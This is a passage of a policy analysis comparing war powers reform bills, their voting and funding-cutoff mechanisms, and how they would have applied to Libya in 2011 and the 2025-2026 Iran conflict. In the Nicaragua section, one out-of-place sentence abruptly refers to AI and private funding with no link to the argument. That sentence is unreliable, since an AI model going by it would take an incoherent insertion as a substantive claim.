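The next table compares the outcomes of the two bills at different levels of support in the Senate. In each scenario, the president wants to continue a war Congress has not authorized, all 100 senators vote, the House divides in the same proportions, and the vice president breaks a tie in the president's favor.

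| Senators who support the war | 2014 bill | 2021 bill |
|---|---|---|
| **60 or more** | Continues | Continues |
| **50 to 59** | Continues | May end, because opponents can filibuster the authorization |
| **34 to 49** | Continues after a veto | Ends |
| **33 or fewer** | Ends if Congress votes on disapproval | Ends |

The bills differ most clearly when between 34 and 49 senators support a war. Under the 2014 bill, the war continues even though most of Congress opposes it. Feingold told the Senate committee that this could not be what the framers intended when they gave Congress the power to declare war.

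Baker replied that losing such a vote would seriously damage a president's ability to continue. Events in 2019 and 2020 did not support his prediction. In December 2018 the Senate passed a joint resolution to end American involvement in the war in Yemen. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was the first to pass the Senate under the fast-track procedure created in 1983. Congress then passed a Yemen resolution in 2019 and one on Iran in 2020. President Trump vetoed both, and Congress failed to override him.

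He also vetoed measures against arms sales and a national emergency. The advocacy group Protect Democracy counted nine vetoes across the three subjects in those two years (*The Bipartisan and Bicameral Congressional Push to Rebalance National Security Powers*, 2021). That figure looks too high, since two vetoes on war, three on arms sales and two on the emergency at the Mexican border make seven. Congress overrode none of them.

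The majorities were well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Anderson reports that the Senate voted 50 to 47 in May 2026 to take an Iran resolution out of committee, which was also well short. With 97 senators voting, an override would have needed 65 votes.

Under the 2021 bill, the president's veto would lose most of its value in negotiations. If he vetoed an authorization because he considered it too narrow, he would have no authorization at all and would have to stop hostilities on day 20.

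### The missing fast track in the 2021 bill

The 2021 bill has its own serious flaw. Its war powers title gives expedited procedures only to a resolution disapproving a war. An authorization, which the president needs to continue the war, would go through Congress under ordinary rules.

In the Senate, those rules allow a filibuster. Ending one takes 60 votes and several days, and senators can debate both the motion to take up a bill and the bill itself. Forty-one senators could therefore prevent a vote until day 20 and end a war that the other 59 supported. In the House, leaders who opposed the war could keep the authorization off the schedule.

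The 2021 bill's lack of a fast track for authorizing war looks accidental. The War Powers Resolution, which the bill would repeal, has one, and section 204 of the bill creates one for arms sales by applying the war powers title's procedures to resolutions that authorize a sale. It is hard to see why senators should be able to filibuster a resolution authorizing war but not one authorizing an arms sale.

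Protect Democracy supported the bill and did not mention the problem. It argued that members who favored a war would have to make that clear "through a recorded vote". The war could not continue without such a vote, but nothing in the war powers title guarantees that one would be held.

The fast track for disapproval would do little in a new war. If a senator introduced a resolution on day 1, the committee could hold it through day 10, and the Senate could take it up on day 13. The president would then have ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and by then the 20-day limit would normally have passed. The procedure would be more useful for ending a war that Congress had already authorized, but opponents would still need enough votes to override a veto.

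Senators who opposed a war already under way would have a strong reason to filibuster, because delay alone would end the war. A supporter of the bill could reply that senators rarely filibuster when troops are already fighting, and could cite the 2001 and 2002 authorizations, which the Senate took up by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Research Service. But both had broad support, and the president had not yet gone to war, so opponents had much less reason to delay. Some people may think that a war should need 60 votes in the Senate anyway, but then the bill should require them openly.

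A drafter who added a sentence like the one on arms sales would also need to shorten the committee stage to perhaps three days. Otherwise, if members introduced an authorization on day 7, the committee could keep it through day 16, and the floor vote could not begin until day 19. Both chambers would then have two days to pass the same text and get it signed.

The procedure would also have to allow some amendments, since an authorization has to define a mission and name an enemy. The Senate's rule for resolutions that remove forces would be suitable. In 2018 senators decided 96 to 3 that amendments to these resolutions must be germane, meaning relevant to the subject.

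An unrelated amendment can make a resolution lose its fast-track status. In February 2019 the House added a passage on combating anti-Semitism to its Yemen resolution. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, reportedly found the passage too unrelated for the resolution to keep that status, so the Senate had to pass its own resolution and send it to the House.

Either chamber can also suspend a fast track, because the Constitution lets each one set its own rules, as both bills acknowledge. The House has several times adopted rules that suspended the War Powers Resolution's procedures for a particular measure or country. In 2025 it decided that days set aside for work in members' districts would no longer count toward the law's deadlines for concurrent resolutions that remove forces. If the House did something similar, the war would continue without a vote under the 2014 bill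 but end under the 2021 bill. The 2021 bill would therefore give the president's supporters a reason to keep the procedure working.

### The case against letting silence end a war

Baker told both committees that the 1973 law "purports to allow Congress to halt military campaigns" by doing nothing. The Commission thought this encouraged members to avoid decisions, so under its draft, inaction would no longer halt a campaign. The draft would give Congress a clear way to vote on a war, and the Commission wrote that a Congress that didn't use it could "hardly complain" afterward.

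One reason for this view is that outsiders can't easily tell why Congress failed to act. Congress might fail to authorize a war because most members oppose it, because the two chambers cannot agree on how long the authorization should last, or because 41 senators filibuster it. Pulling troops out of a war can be as consequential as sending them in, and voters should be able to tell who decided to withdraw them.

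Presidents also resist a rule that ends their wars automatically, as their reports under the 1973 law show. The Commission wanted a law that presidents would follow, and thought they were more likely to accept a duty to consult than a deadline.

The 2021 bill is open to two further objections. It allows at most ten extra days for withdrawal, which might be enough for an air campaign but not for a large army on the ground. It also drops the 1973 law's exception for when an attack on the United States prevents Congress from meeting. If an attack on Washington kept Congress from meeting for a month, the president would have to stop fighting overseas on day 20, or withdraw by day 30, which the sponsors presumably did not intend.

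### The case for letting silence end a war

Baker objects to letting Congress end a war by doing nothing. Supporters of the 2021 bill can reply that it is also odd to let a president continue a war because Congress has done nothing. Under the Commission's rule, no majority in Congress would ever have to support a war. At the House hearing, Ros-Lehtinen asked the witnesses why they had changed the default.

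Joe Biden, then a senator, took the opposite position in 1988. He accepted that a president could act alone in an emergency, but thought any sustained use of force needed "an affirmative decision of the entire government, including Congress" (quoted by Protect Democracy).

Passing any law is difficult, so the default rule usually favors whoever benefits from delay. Protect Democracy says Congress has never halted or reversed a president's unilateral action on war, arms sales or emergencies. Under the 2021 bill, the president and his supporters would have to assemble a majority, which they are better placed to do than scattered opponents because a president can brief members and address the country.

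Supporters of the 2021 bill have the better argument about who should need a majority, because a war that most of Congress opposes should not continue just because 34 senators vote to sustain a veto. But Baker's side is right that a filibuster or a scheduling dispute should not end a war. A drafter could address both concerns by keeping the 2021 deadline and guaranteeing a vote on authorization before it expires. If a majority in either chamber voted no, the war would end, and every member would have taken a position.

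Such a law would still need an exception for when Congress cannot meet, and it should give a large ground force more than ten days to leave. It would also be harder to enact than the Commission's draft, because few presidents would sign a bill that ended their ability to continue a war with the support of a third of one chamber.

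## Stopping the money automatically

Presidents have been able to ignore war powers deadlines partly because they already have the money to keep fighting. Congress usually funds the armed forces a year at a time and seldom specifies which wars they may fight. The 2021 bill would back its deadline with a ban on spending that takes effect without a further vote. The Commission's draft and the 2014 bill have nothing similar.

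### What section 108 forbids

Under section 108 of the U.S. Senate's 2021 bill, no federal money could pay for an operation by United States forces in any of these cases:

- the president needed authorization in advance and did not get it;
- the president acted in self-defense, and Congress did not authorize the operation by the 20-day deadline;
- Congress has enacted a resolution disapproving the operation.

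The ban covers obligating money as well as spending it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* explains that the government obligates money when it signs a contract and spends it when it pays the contractor. The Pentagon therefore could not order supplies for a banned war and hope that Congress would lift the ban before payment was due.

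Section 108 would also be permanent, unlike many spending bans. In February 1976 Congress barred most spending on Angola, where the United States had been secretly helping one side in a civil war. But the ban was part of a defense appropriations act and would lapse with the fiscal year, so Congress passed a permanent one that June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007).

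If a president started a war of choice without approval, funding would end on the first day. Just Security's *A Giant Step Forward for War Powers Reform*, by two former executive branch lawyers, suggests that even a president acting in self-defense would use less force, because he would have little reason to begin a buildup he might soon be unable to pay for. That is plausible, but the cutoff might also tempt him to do as much damage as possible in the 20 days before it takes effect.

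### Who would need to pass a law

Once Congress has appropriated money, it normally has to pass a new law to stop a president from spending it on a war, and the president can veto that law. In 2007 Congress passed a bill that funded the war in Iraq but set a deadline for ending some operations there. President George W. Bush vetoed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* (2011), Congress failed to override the veto and then passed a version with no withdrawal timetable.

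Section 108 would reverse this, because the ban would already be law. The president would need both chambers to pass an authorization, and a third of one chamber could no longer protect his funding.

Congress can already cut off future funding without a new law by refusing to appropriate more money. The Congressional Research Service points out that a majority of one chamber is enough, since a president can't force Congress to pass a spending bill. But this doesn't affect money Congress has already provided, and it may hurt operations that nobody wants to end.

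Democrats faced this problem over Iran in late 2026. Government funding was due to run out on December 11, and a new bill needed 60 votes in a Senate with 53 Republicans. Democrats could block the bill, but that would shut down much of the government. In the Dominican Republic Post's *Can Trump continue with Iran war despite funding restrictions?* (2026), Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, says his party wanted neither to fund the war nor to cause a shutdown, and asks, "how do you solve that?"

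On December 1, Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley proposed an amendment that would bar the Pentagon from funding any use of force against Iran until Congress authorized it. In return, Democrats offered to approve some of the money the administration wanted to replace munitions, according to Gulf News' *US Democrats use shutdown threat to challenge Trump's Iran war*. The parties had not reached a deal by December 5, and any deal would need President Trump's approval. If section 108 had been law, Democrats would not have needed to offer a trade or threaten a shutdown.

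Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall well short of the votes needed to override a veto. They will have to wait for bills that the president wants badly enough to accept limits on the war.

### What officials risk by spending the money anyway

The Constitution lets the Treasury pay out money only if Congress has appropriated it by law. Just Security cites the Antideficiency Act as support for section 108. The Act makes it illegal for officials to spend or commit more than Congress has made available for a purpose, and if Congress bans spending on a war, that amount is zero.

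An official who breaks the Antideficiency Act can be suspended without pay or dismissed. Doing so knowingly and willfully is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. The head of the agency must report any violation to the president and Congress, and send a copy of the report to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Officials who certify payments may also have to repay illegal ones with their own money.

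These rules matter because a president can't run a war alone. Officials have to sign the fuel contracts and approve the invoices, so the president could break the law only if they broke it too, as in Stone's plan for nuclear weapons. An official who would never defy the president over the Constitution might still hesitate to sign if it meant risking their pension.

But the criminal penalty is a weak threat. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute, and it has apparently never prosecuted anyone under the Antideficiency Act. The department's lawyers could also issue an opinion that the ban does not apply, which would make a willful violation very hard to prove. The president could pardon anyone who still risked prosecution.

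Auditors can publicize a violation but can't stop a payment. In 2014 the GAO concluded that the Pentagon had violated the Antideficiency Act when it exchanged five Guantánamo Bay detainees for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. Congress had barred spending on detainee transfers unless it received 30 days' notice. The Obama administration disputed the finding, and nobody faced charges.

Section 108 might have more effect in court. The Congressional Research Service found that judges tend to stay out of war powers disputes while Congress still has unused ways to end a war. When a federal judge dismissed a suit over the 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, one reason was that Congress had not barred the president from spending money on it. Section 108 would have barred that spending. The president's lawyers could answer that a ban passed years earlier is weak evidence of what the current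 Congress wants, and the members of Congress who sued would still have to show they had a right to sue.

### Indochina, Somalia and Nicaragua

The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2007 that funding cutoffs had been "much more efficacious" than the War Powers Resolution in carrying out Congress's wishes. The historical cases support this, but they also suggest that Congress rarely manages to cut off money while a president is still determined to fight a large war.

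The Senate rejected a ban on funds for the Vietnam War by 55 votes to 39 in 1970, and a similar one by 55 to 42 in 1971. The first ban Congress enacted, in January 1971, applied to American ground troops and advisers in Cambodia. The troops had already left by the previous June, and the bombing continued.

By the spring of 1973, the United States had signed a ceasefire with North Vietnam and withdrawn its troops, but it was still bombing Cambodia. Congress passed a funding bill that would have ended the bombing, and President Nixon vetoed it on June 27. But the budget year was about to end and the government needed new funding, so on July 1 he signed two bills that banned spending on combat anywhere in Indochina after August 15. The bombing stopped that day.

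The ban ended a campaign that was already unpopular, and it also made it illegal for Nixon to keep a promise to South Vietnam. According to the Congressional Research Service, he had privately promised the country's president "swift and severe retaliatory action" if North Vietnam broke the ceasefire. Congress could not override Nixon's veto, so it accepted six more weeks of bombing in exchange for the ban.

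**Somalia.** In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and President Clinton announced that the troops would leave by March 31, 1994. Congress then voted to end funding after that date. Clinton could ask for more time, but only Congress could grant it. A small force could stay to protect diplomats and other Americans. The troops left on schedule, but because the funding cutoff followed Clinton's own plan, it shows only that Congress can hold a president to a date he has chosen.

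**Nicaragua.** The Boland amendments restricted American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The 1982 version banned spending for the purpose of overthrowing that government, but the Reagan administration said its aid had other purposes. In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from giving any support to military operations in Nicaragua.

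The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, then took over the work. They raised money from Saudi Arabia and private donors, and diverted profits from secretly selling arms to Iran. Defenders of this scheme, known as the Iran-Contra affair, argued that the ban did not apply to the council because it was not an intelligence agency. Several officials were convicted of crimes such as withholding information from Congress, but appeals courts overturned the two best-known convictions and the first President Bush pardoned six people. No court convicted anyone of breaking the spending ban.

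Section 108 would close the loophole about agencies, because the 2021 bill covers military and paramilitary personnel working for any part of the government. It would only partly close the loophole about money. The ban applies to funds "appropriated or otherwise made available under any law", which arguably doesn't include a foreign king's gift to a private bank account. This limit would matter even more for AI, where private companies supply most of the money. Section 108 also applies only to activities by United States forces, so a president could still send cash or weapons to a foreign army if no American personnel went with them.

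### Kosovo and section 109

Congress can also undermine its own position by paying for a war it has declined to approve. On March 24, 1999, Clinton began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its government's violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Senate had passed a resolution supporting air strikes the day before. On April 28 the House took four votes, all recorded by the Congressional Research Service:

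| Measure | Result in the House |
|---|---|
| **Ban money for ground troops unless Congress authorized them** | Passed, 249 to 180 |
| **Order the president to withdraw** | Failed, 139 to 290 |
| **Declare war** | Failed, 2 to 427 |
| **Support the air campaign** | Failed on a tie, 213 to 213 |

Some members apparently wanted neither to stop the bombing nor to approve it. On May 6 the House also voted 301 to 117 against a ban on using money from a new funding bill for a ground invasion. On May 20 Congress gave final approval to a bill that provided billions of dollars for the operation. The 60-day limit passed five days later, and Clinton continued the bombing.

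The Justice Department later argued that Congress had authorized the campaign to continue by approving this money. The War Powers Resolution bars inferring authorization from an appropriation, but the department reasoned that the Congress of 1973 could not limit how a later Congress authorizes a war.

A federal appeals court had made a similar inference about Cambodia. Members who opposed the bombing said that Nixon's vetoes had coerced Congress into accepting a compromise that delayed the end of the bombing until August 15. The Congressional Research Service reports that the court nevertheless held that the funding laws gave him enough authority to continue.

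Section 109 of the 2021 bill tightens the rule from 1973. A funding law would count as authorization only if it expressly authorized the use of forces and stated that it was meant to satisfy the bill's requirements. The rule would apply to keeping forces in a conflict as well as sending them, and nobody could infer authorization from a United Nations resolution.

This would work well against a claim that the ordinary defense budget had authorized a war. It would be weaker against a bill like the one in 1999, which funded a particular campaign. A president's lawyers could argue that Congress had knowingly paid for the war and so had overridden both section 109 and the ban in section 108. Congress could prevent this by repeating the ban in every emergency funding bill, but members reluctant to vote on a war might well leave it out.

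### How a president could keep paying for a war

**Moving money between accounts.** Congress lets the Pentagon transfer some money between purposes. In 1973 both chambers voted to stop it from transferring $430 million to cover costs in Southeast Asia, including the bombing of Cambodia, but the ban was in the bill that Nixon vetoed. In 2019, after Congress refused most of the money Trump wanted for a border wall, his administration used transfer authority to shift $2.5 billion of military funds to it. Section 108 should prevent such transfers from funding a banned war, because it covers money made available under any law, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That wording would also override a law dating from 1861 that lets the military order food, fuel and other necessities before Congress has paid for them.

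**Using what the military already has.** A war fought with existing forces and weapons would be harder to stop. A warship's crew draws the same pay whether the ship is bombing a country or training off Virginia, and its missiles may have been bought years earlier. The salaries and fuel come from general accounts that pay for thousands of activities. On a fair reading, section 108 bans using any of that money for the war, including a pilot's pay for the hours of a bombing run. But auditors would find it hard to separate those hours from the rest, and the administration could claim that it was spending nothing extra. A drafter could require the Pentagon to open a separate account for each operation on the day the operation begins.

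**Denying that the ban applies.** The money stops only if the operation needs authorization, so any dispute over whether there are "hostilities" is also a dispute over funding. PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported that the administration claimed a ceasefire had ended hostilities with Iran, though Trump's letter to Congress made clear that the war might be far from over. After the ceasefire collapsed, the administration restarted the count toward the deadline, and senators from both parties asked whether it was evading the law, according to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026).

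The 2021 bill counts force as hostilities even if it is intermittent, and Just Security expects this to stop presidents from restarting the clock after each round of fighting. It probably would if the pause lasted only a few days. But the bill doesn't specify how long a pause would have to be to restart the clock, and after a three-month ceasefire, a lawyer could more plausibly argue that the president was introducing forces again and had another 20 days of funding.

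**A president could claim that Congress can't defund forces in the field.** When Bush vetoed the 2007 bill, he argued that its restrictions infringed on his powers as commander in chief. That argument has some force against a law that directs how commanders fight, for example by limiting which units they can send. It is much weaker against a law that ends an operation, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and fund the armed forces. Still, few judges would want to order a president to stop paying for ammunition while troops were under fire.

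### Spending limits in 2025 and 2026

Congress had not enacted a ban on spending for the Iran war by December 5, 2026, so nobody knew whether the administration would obey one. The administration's handling of other spending laws gives some reason for doubt. During the 43-day shutdown in the fall of 2025, it paid troops with about $8 billion that Congress had provided for military research. Budget experts questioned whether this was legal, but few members of Congress wanted to object to soldiers getting paid. The GAO also found several times in 2025 that the administration had illegally withheld money Congress had told it to spend.

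The administration has nevertheless treated money as a more serious constraint than resolutions. In September the House voted for a third time to limit the war, and CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* noted that the earlier votes had not stopped it. But when Democrats threatened to withhold funding, White House officials joined the negotiations. *Trump Takes a Shot at Democrats Threatening To Cut Iran War Funding* (DeCamp, 2026) reported Trump's claim that the war was "funded" through January. He also acknowledged that the next Congress might constrain him.

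In an Associated Press story carried by Gulf News, Democrats conceded that the administration might try to get around a ban. Their amendment allows defensive operations, and Trump has repeatedly called the war defensive. To limit this problem, the amendment defines the use of force to include a naval blockade, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026). It would also require the administration to notify Congress within three days of any defensive operation. Section 108 has no general exception for defense, so a president could not continue the funding past day 20 just by calling a war defensive.

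### Would a cutoff endanger troops?

Members who want to end a war may still refuse to cut its funding because they fear leaving soldiers without supplies. The 2021 bill addresses this by allowing a ten-day extension for withdrawal. The funding deadline in Section 108 comes from the same clause, so funding would continue through the extension.

But the extension covers only operations that began in self-defense. If a president sent troops into a war of choice without approval, section 108 would cut off the money immediately, with no funded period for withdrawal. The same would happen if Congress passed a law disapproving a war already under way. The sponsors can't have meant to strand an army because a president broke the law. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that bringing troops home doesn't need authorization, but soldiers' safety shouldn't depend on that argument.

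Earlier drafters handled this better. The 1971 proposal to end funding for the Vietnam War would have let the president protect troops as they withdrew, and the Somalia ban gave them more than four months to leave. Another 1971 proposal made its exception too broad. It would have banned bombing in Indochina unless the president decided it was necessary to protect withdrawing forces, so he could have continued for as long as the withdrawal lasted. A drafter could allow spending to withdraw troops and defend them as they leave, but require Congress to approve any extension beyond a fixed date.

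### Why the Commission left out a cutoff

An automatic funding cutoff would not have fit the National War Powers Commission's draft. To cut off money for unauthorized wars, a law must define which wars need authorization, and the Commission's members had agreed to leave that question open. A cutoff would also have let Congress end a war by doing nothing, which was Baker's main objection to the 1973 deadline. Finally, the Commission wanted a procedure that presidents would accept, and a president would have strong reason to veto a standing ban on funding unauthorized wars.

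Under the Commission's draft, Congress would keep its ordinary power to refuse money, which Baker could fairly call stronger than anything a consultation statute could add. But members would have to use that power in the middle of a war, probably through a bill that also paid for many other things. Section 108 would let Congress make that decision before any troops were in danger.

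## Running the three texts against real operations

Three American air campaigns test the proposals in different ways: seven months of operations over Libya in 2011, one night of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the war with Iran that began in February 2026. None of the proposals was law at the time, so the dates in this table are inferred from the proposals' wording.

| | Libya, from March 19, 2011 | Iran's nuclear sites, June 21, 2025 | Iran war, from February 28, 2026 |
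|---|---|---|---|
| **Commission's draft and 2014 bill: consult the joint committee** | Before the first strike, or by March 22 | Not required | Before the first strike, or by March 3 |
| **Commission's draft: Congress votes on approval** | By April 18 | Not required | By March 30 |
| **2014 bill: leaders introduce a resolution of approval** | By April 18 | Not required | By March 30 |
| **2014 bill: committees lose control of it** | April 25 | Not required | April 6 |
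| **2021 bill: Congress authorizes the operation** | Before the first strike | Before the first strike | Before the first strike |
| **2021 bill: fighting stops, if the president could claim self-defense** | April 8 | Already over | March 20 |

The table also leaves everyone's actions as they were under the 1973 law, although a different law would have changed them. Presidents plan operations with legal deadlines in mind, and members of Congress vote differently when a vote has consequences.

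### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was closing in on Benghazi, the center of a revolt against his rule. The United Nations Security Council authorized force to protect civilians on March 17. President Obama discussed the plan with congressional leaders on March 18, some of them by telephone, and reportedly told them he expected the United States to be actively involved for days, not weeks. The strikes began on March 19, and he sent Congress a written report on March 21.

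NATO took command at the end of the month. American aircraft kept refueling allied planes and gathering intelligence, and American drones fired missiles. The 60-day limit passed on May 20 without authorization, and on June 15 the administration told Congress that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". The campaign ended on October 31.

The House voted four times in June. On June 3 it voted 268 to 145 for a resolution opposing the use of ground troops and criticizing Obama for not explaining the operation. The same day it refused, 148 to 265, to order a withdrawal. On June 24 it rejected a one-year authorization, 123 to 295, and a bill to restrict the operation's funding, 180 to 238. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved an authorization, but the full Senate never voted on it.

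Neither the Commission's draft nor the 2014 bill uses "hostilities" as its trigger, so Obama could not have used his argument about that word. He might have avoided advance consultation by predicting a combat role of less than a week. But American forces led the bombing for 12 days before NATO took over, so the operation would have qualified on any reading. None of the exceptions fits well. The one for humanitarian missions covers only natural disasters, and the one for state sponsors of terrorism is a poor fit because Libya had been off that list since 2006.

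The March 18 meeting would have been weak evidence of consultation. The United States had already voted at the Security Council to authorize force, and Obama announced his ultimatum to Gaddafi that day, so the leaders could hardly have discussed whether to take part.

The compulsory vote would have mattered more than the meeting. Congress would have faced a resolution of approval in the second half of April, whereas the House did not vote until June and the Senate never did. But the House's later votes suggest that defeating the resolution would not have ended the operation. The House refused to order a withdrawal in June, so it probably would not have passed a resolution of disapproval, let alone overridden a veto.

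Under the 2021 bill, the same votes would have produced the opposite result. Nobody had attacked the United States, so Obama would have needed authorization before the first strike, and without it he could not lawfully have spent money on the operation. Even if he had qualified for the self-defense exception, he would have had to stop on April 8. The drone strikes would have counted as hostilities. If the United States had only refueled allied planes, he could have argued that it was not a party to the conflict.

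If Obama had waited for a statute, Gaddafi's troops might have reached Benghazi first. Two days passed between the Security Council's vote and the first strikes, and Congress was leaving for a week's recess. A supporter of the bill could answer that the danger had been obvious for weeks, and that the Senate had found time on March 1 to urge the Security Council to consider a no-fly zone.

The House's vote against authorization also doesn't reliably show how it would have voted under the 2021 bill. Members could reject the authorization on June 24 knowing that the bombing would continue. Some of them might have voted for it if a "no" had forced the United States to stop in the middle of a NATO campaign.

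### The June 2025 strikes and Berman's question

On June 21, 2025, eight days after Israel began bombing Iran, American bombers and a submarine attacked three Iranian nuclear sites. The strikes took less than half an hour. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar on June 23, and a ceasefire took hold the next day.

The administration told the Republican leaders of the House and Senate in advance. The Democratic leaders received a brief notice without details shortly before President Trump announced the attack, and the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees heard nothing beforehand. Trump sent Congress a written report on June 23. Four days later, an attempt to advance Kaine's resolution against further hostilities with Iran failed in the Senate by 47 votes to 53.

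The need for secrecy explains little of this. Trump had said publicly on June 19 that he would decide within two weeks whether to attack. The possibility was so well known that, the day before the strikes, *The Law of Going to War With Iran* (Anderson, 2025) discussed whether he had the legal authority to attack and concluded that the executive branch probably believed he did. The bombers then flew for about 18 hours to reach their targets. The administration did share the plan with some members of Congress, whom it chose by party.

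At the 2009 House hearing, Berman asked whether a president would have to consult anyone before a short strike on nuclear sites that might start a longer war. Christopher answered that such a strike would probably last more than seven days, which would bring it under the Commission's draft.

Trump could honestly have expected the 2025 strikes on Iran to end within a week, so neither the Commission's draft nor the 2014 bill would have required him to consult the joint committee, before or afterward. The only specific duty under the 2014 bill might have been to include a line in the classified report due in April 2026, if the administration classed the attack as a reprisal or as preventing an imminent attack. When that report came due, the United States had already been at war with Iran for a month.

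Events support Berman's worry about a longer war more than Christopher's answer to it. The United States attacked Iran a second time eight months after the June 2025 strikes. Nobody can show that those strikes caused the second attack, but members of a committee that met regularly could at least have asked that fall what the president would do if Iran rebuilt the sites.

The 2021 bill would have applied from the first bomb. Trump's report justified the attack partly as collective self-defense of Israel, but the bill's self-defense exception does not cover allies. He would have needed either authorization or a credible claim that Iran was about to attack Americans.

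If he had made that claim, he could have notified Congress on June 23 and certified by June 28 that the operation was over. If he had ignored the bill, the ban on spending would have come too late to stop the attack, because the Pentagon had bought the bombs years before and the aircraft were home within two days. Congress could still have demanded a report on illegal spending.

### The Iran war from February to May 2026

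The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as Brookings notes. The administration sent Congress a written report on March 2, just within the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour deadline. According to Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, the administration described "precision strikes" and called the report "consistent with" the Resolution, but did not cite the clause that starts the 60-day clock.

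The 60 days, counted from the report, ended on May 1. In a letter that day, the administration argued that the April 7 ceasefire had already ended the hostilities. By May 1 the Navy had been blockading Iranian oil exports for more than two weeks, and on April 19 it had disabled an Iranian ship with gunfire. On May 4 the administration started an operation to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces attacked American forces more than ten times in the operation's first two days.

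The administration described the shipping operation as defensive and separate from the earlier war. A 2023 law requires the president to report even defensive attacks to Congress, but Anderson found no public sign by early May that the administration had filed new reports on the blockade or the fighting in the strait. Earlier administrations that treated each round of fighting as a new operation had reported each one.

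The War Powers Resolution gave Congress a fast track for authorizing the war, but nobody used it in time. Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, wanted to authorize limited operations and require the administration to set measures of success and conditions for leaving. Senate leaders refused to expedite her proposal because the law requires members to introduce an authorization at least 30 days before the deadline. On May 7 Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed a House version that would have restricted ground troops and ended combat operations before August.

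### The votes from June to December

Opponents of the war gained support slowly. Anderson counts eight failed resolutions by early May, six of them in the Senate. One House resolution lost by a single vote. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, changed sides on April 30, citing the approaching deadline.

| 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April 16** | House | Concurrent resolution | Failed, 213 to 214 |
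| **April 30** | Senate | Motion on a joint resolution | Failed, 47 to 50 |
| **May 19** | Senate | Motion to take a joint resolution out of committee | Passed, 50 to 47 |
| **June 3** | House | Concurrent resolution, H.Con.Res. 86 | Passed, 215 to 208 |
| **June 23** | Senate | The same concurrent resolution | Passed, 50 to 48 |
| **July 23** | House | Concurrent resolution, H.Con.Res. 89 | Passed, 214 to 208 |
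| **July 23** | Senate | Joint resolution | Failed, 47 to 49 |
| **September 24** | Senate | Motion to advance a resolution | Failed, 49 to 50 |

The measure that passed both chambers, U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), cites section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution. It directs the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack.

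The Senate passed the Iran war powers resolution during a lull. The week before, Trump had signed a memorandum with Iran that gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a broader agreement, according to Newsday's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). Four Republicans voted for the resolution and one Democrat voted against it. Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026) reports that two Republicans were absent, one of them in hospital. If both had come and voted no, the resolution would have failed on a tie.

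The White House said the vote had "no significance", as ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported. In July Trump declared the ceasefire over and resumed the bombing. CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions* (2026) reported that the July 23 votes were the first since he told Congress the war had restarted.

Demand Progress' *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*, a memo from an advocacy group that opposed the war, argues that *Chadha* does not apply to war powers, so the June resolution binds the president. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has introduced a resolution directing the Speaker to sue. But because the June resolution needs a lawsuit to take effect, it could not stop the bombing in July.

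On July 23 the House passed a second concurrent resolution, but the Senate narrowly defeated a joint resolution. Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reports that during the debate the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee read out the names of the 18 American service members who had died by then. He argued that belittling the mission demeaned their service, while Meeks said that they had died in an unauthorized war. Both responses help explain why a vote after the fighting starts is so different from a vote before it.

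On September 24 the Senate rejected an Iran war powers measure by one vote, although Thom Tillis of North Carolina joined three other Republicans in supporting it, CBS News reported in *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. The war was still going on in early December. Anderson expected Democrats to need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster even in the next Congress, and the argument had moved to spending bills.

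### The 2026 war under the 2014 bill

Under the Commission's draft or the 2014 bill, Trump would have had to consult the joint committee before February 28, early enough to exchange views on whether to attack. If he had cited secrecy, he could have waited until March 3. A phone call to a few leaders on the eve of the war would not have been enough in either case.

The president could also have claimed an exception by calling the "precision strikes" a limited reprisal, since Iran is on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. That would have been hard to argue for an attack that killed a head of state and went on for weeks. The seven-day override in the Commission's draft would have ended that argument in the second week of March, but the 2014 bill has no override.

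The compulsory vote would have fallen around the time of the ceasefire. Only John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker, could have introduced the resolution of approval, and they would have had until March 30 to do so. The committees could then have kept it until April 6, one day before the ceasefire. The administration would surely have argued that there was no longer a conflict to approve.

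Thune and Johnson might also have failed to introduce the resolution. Anderson reports that the House's Republican leaders postponed a vote on withdrawal in May, apparently because they expected to lose it. The duty to introduce a resolution is a weak safeguard when only the president's allies can carry it out and they fear the result.

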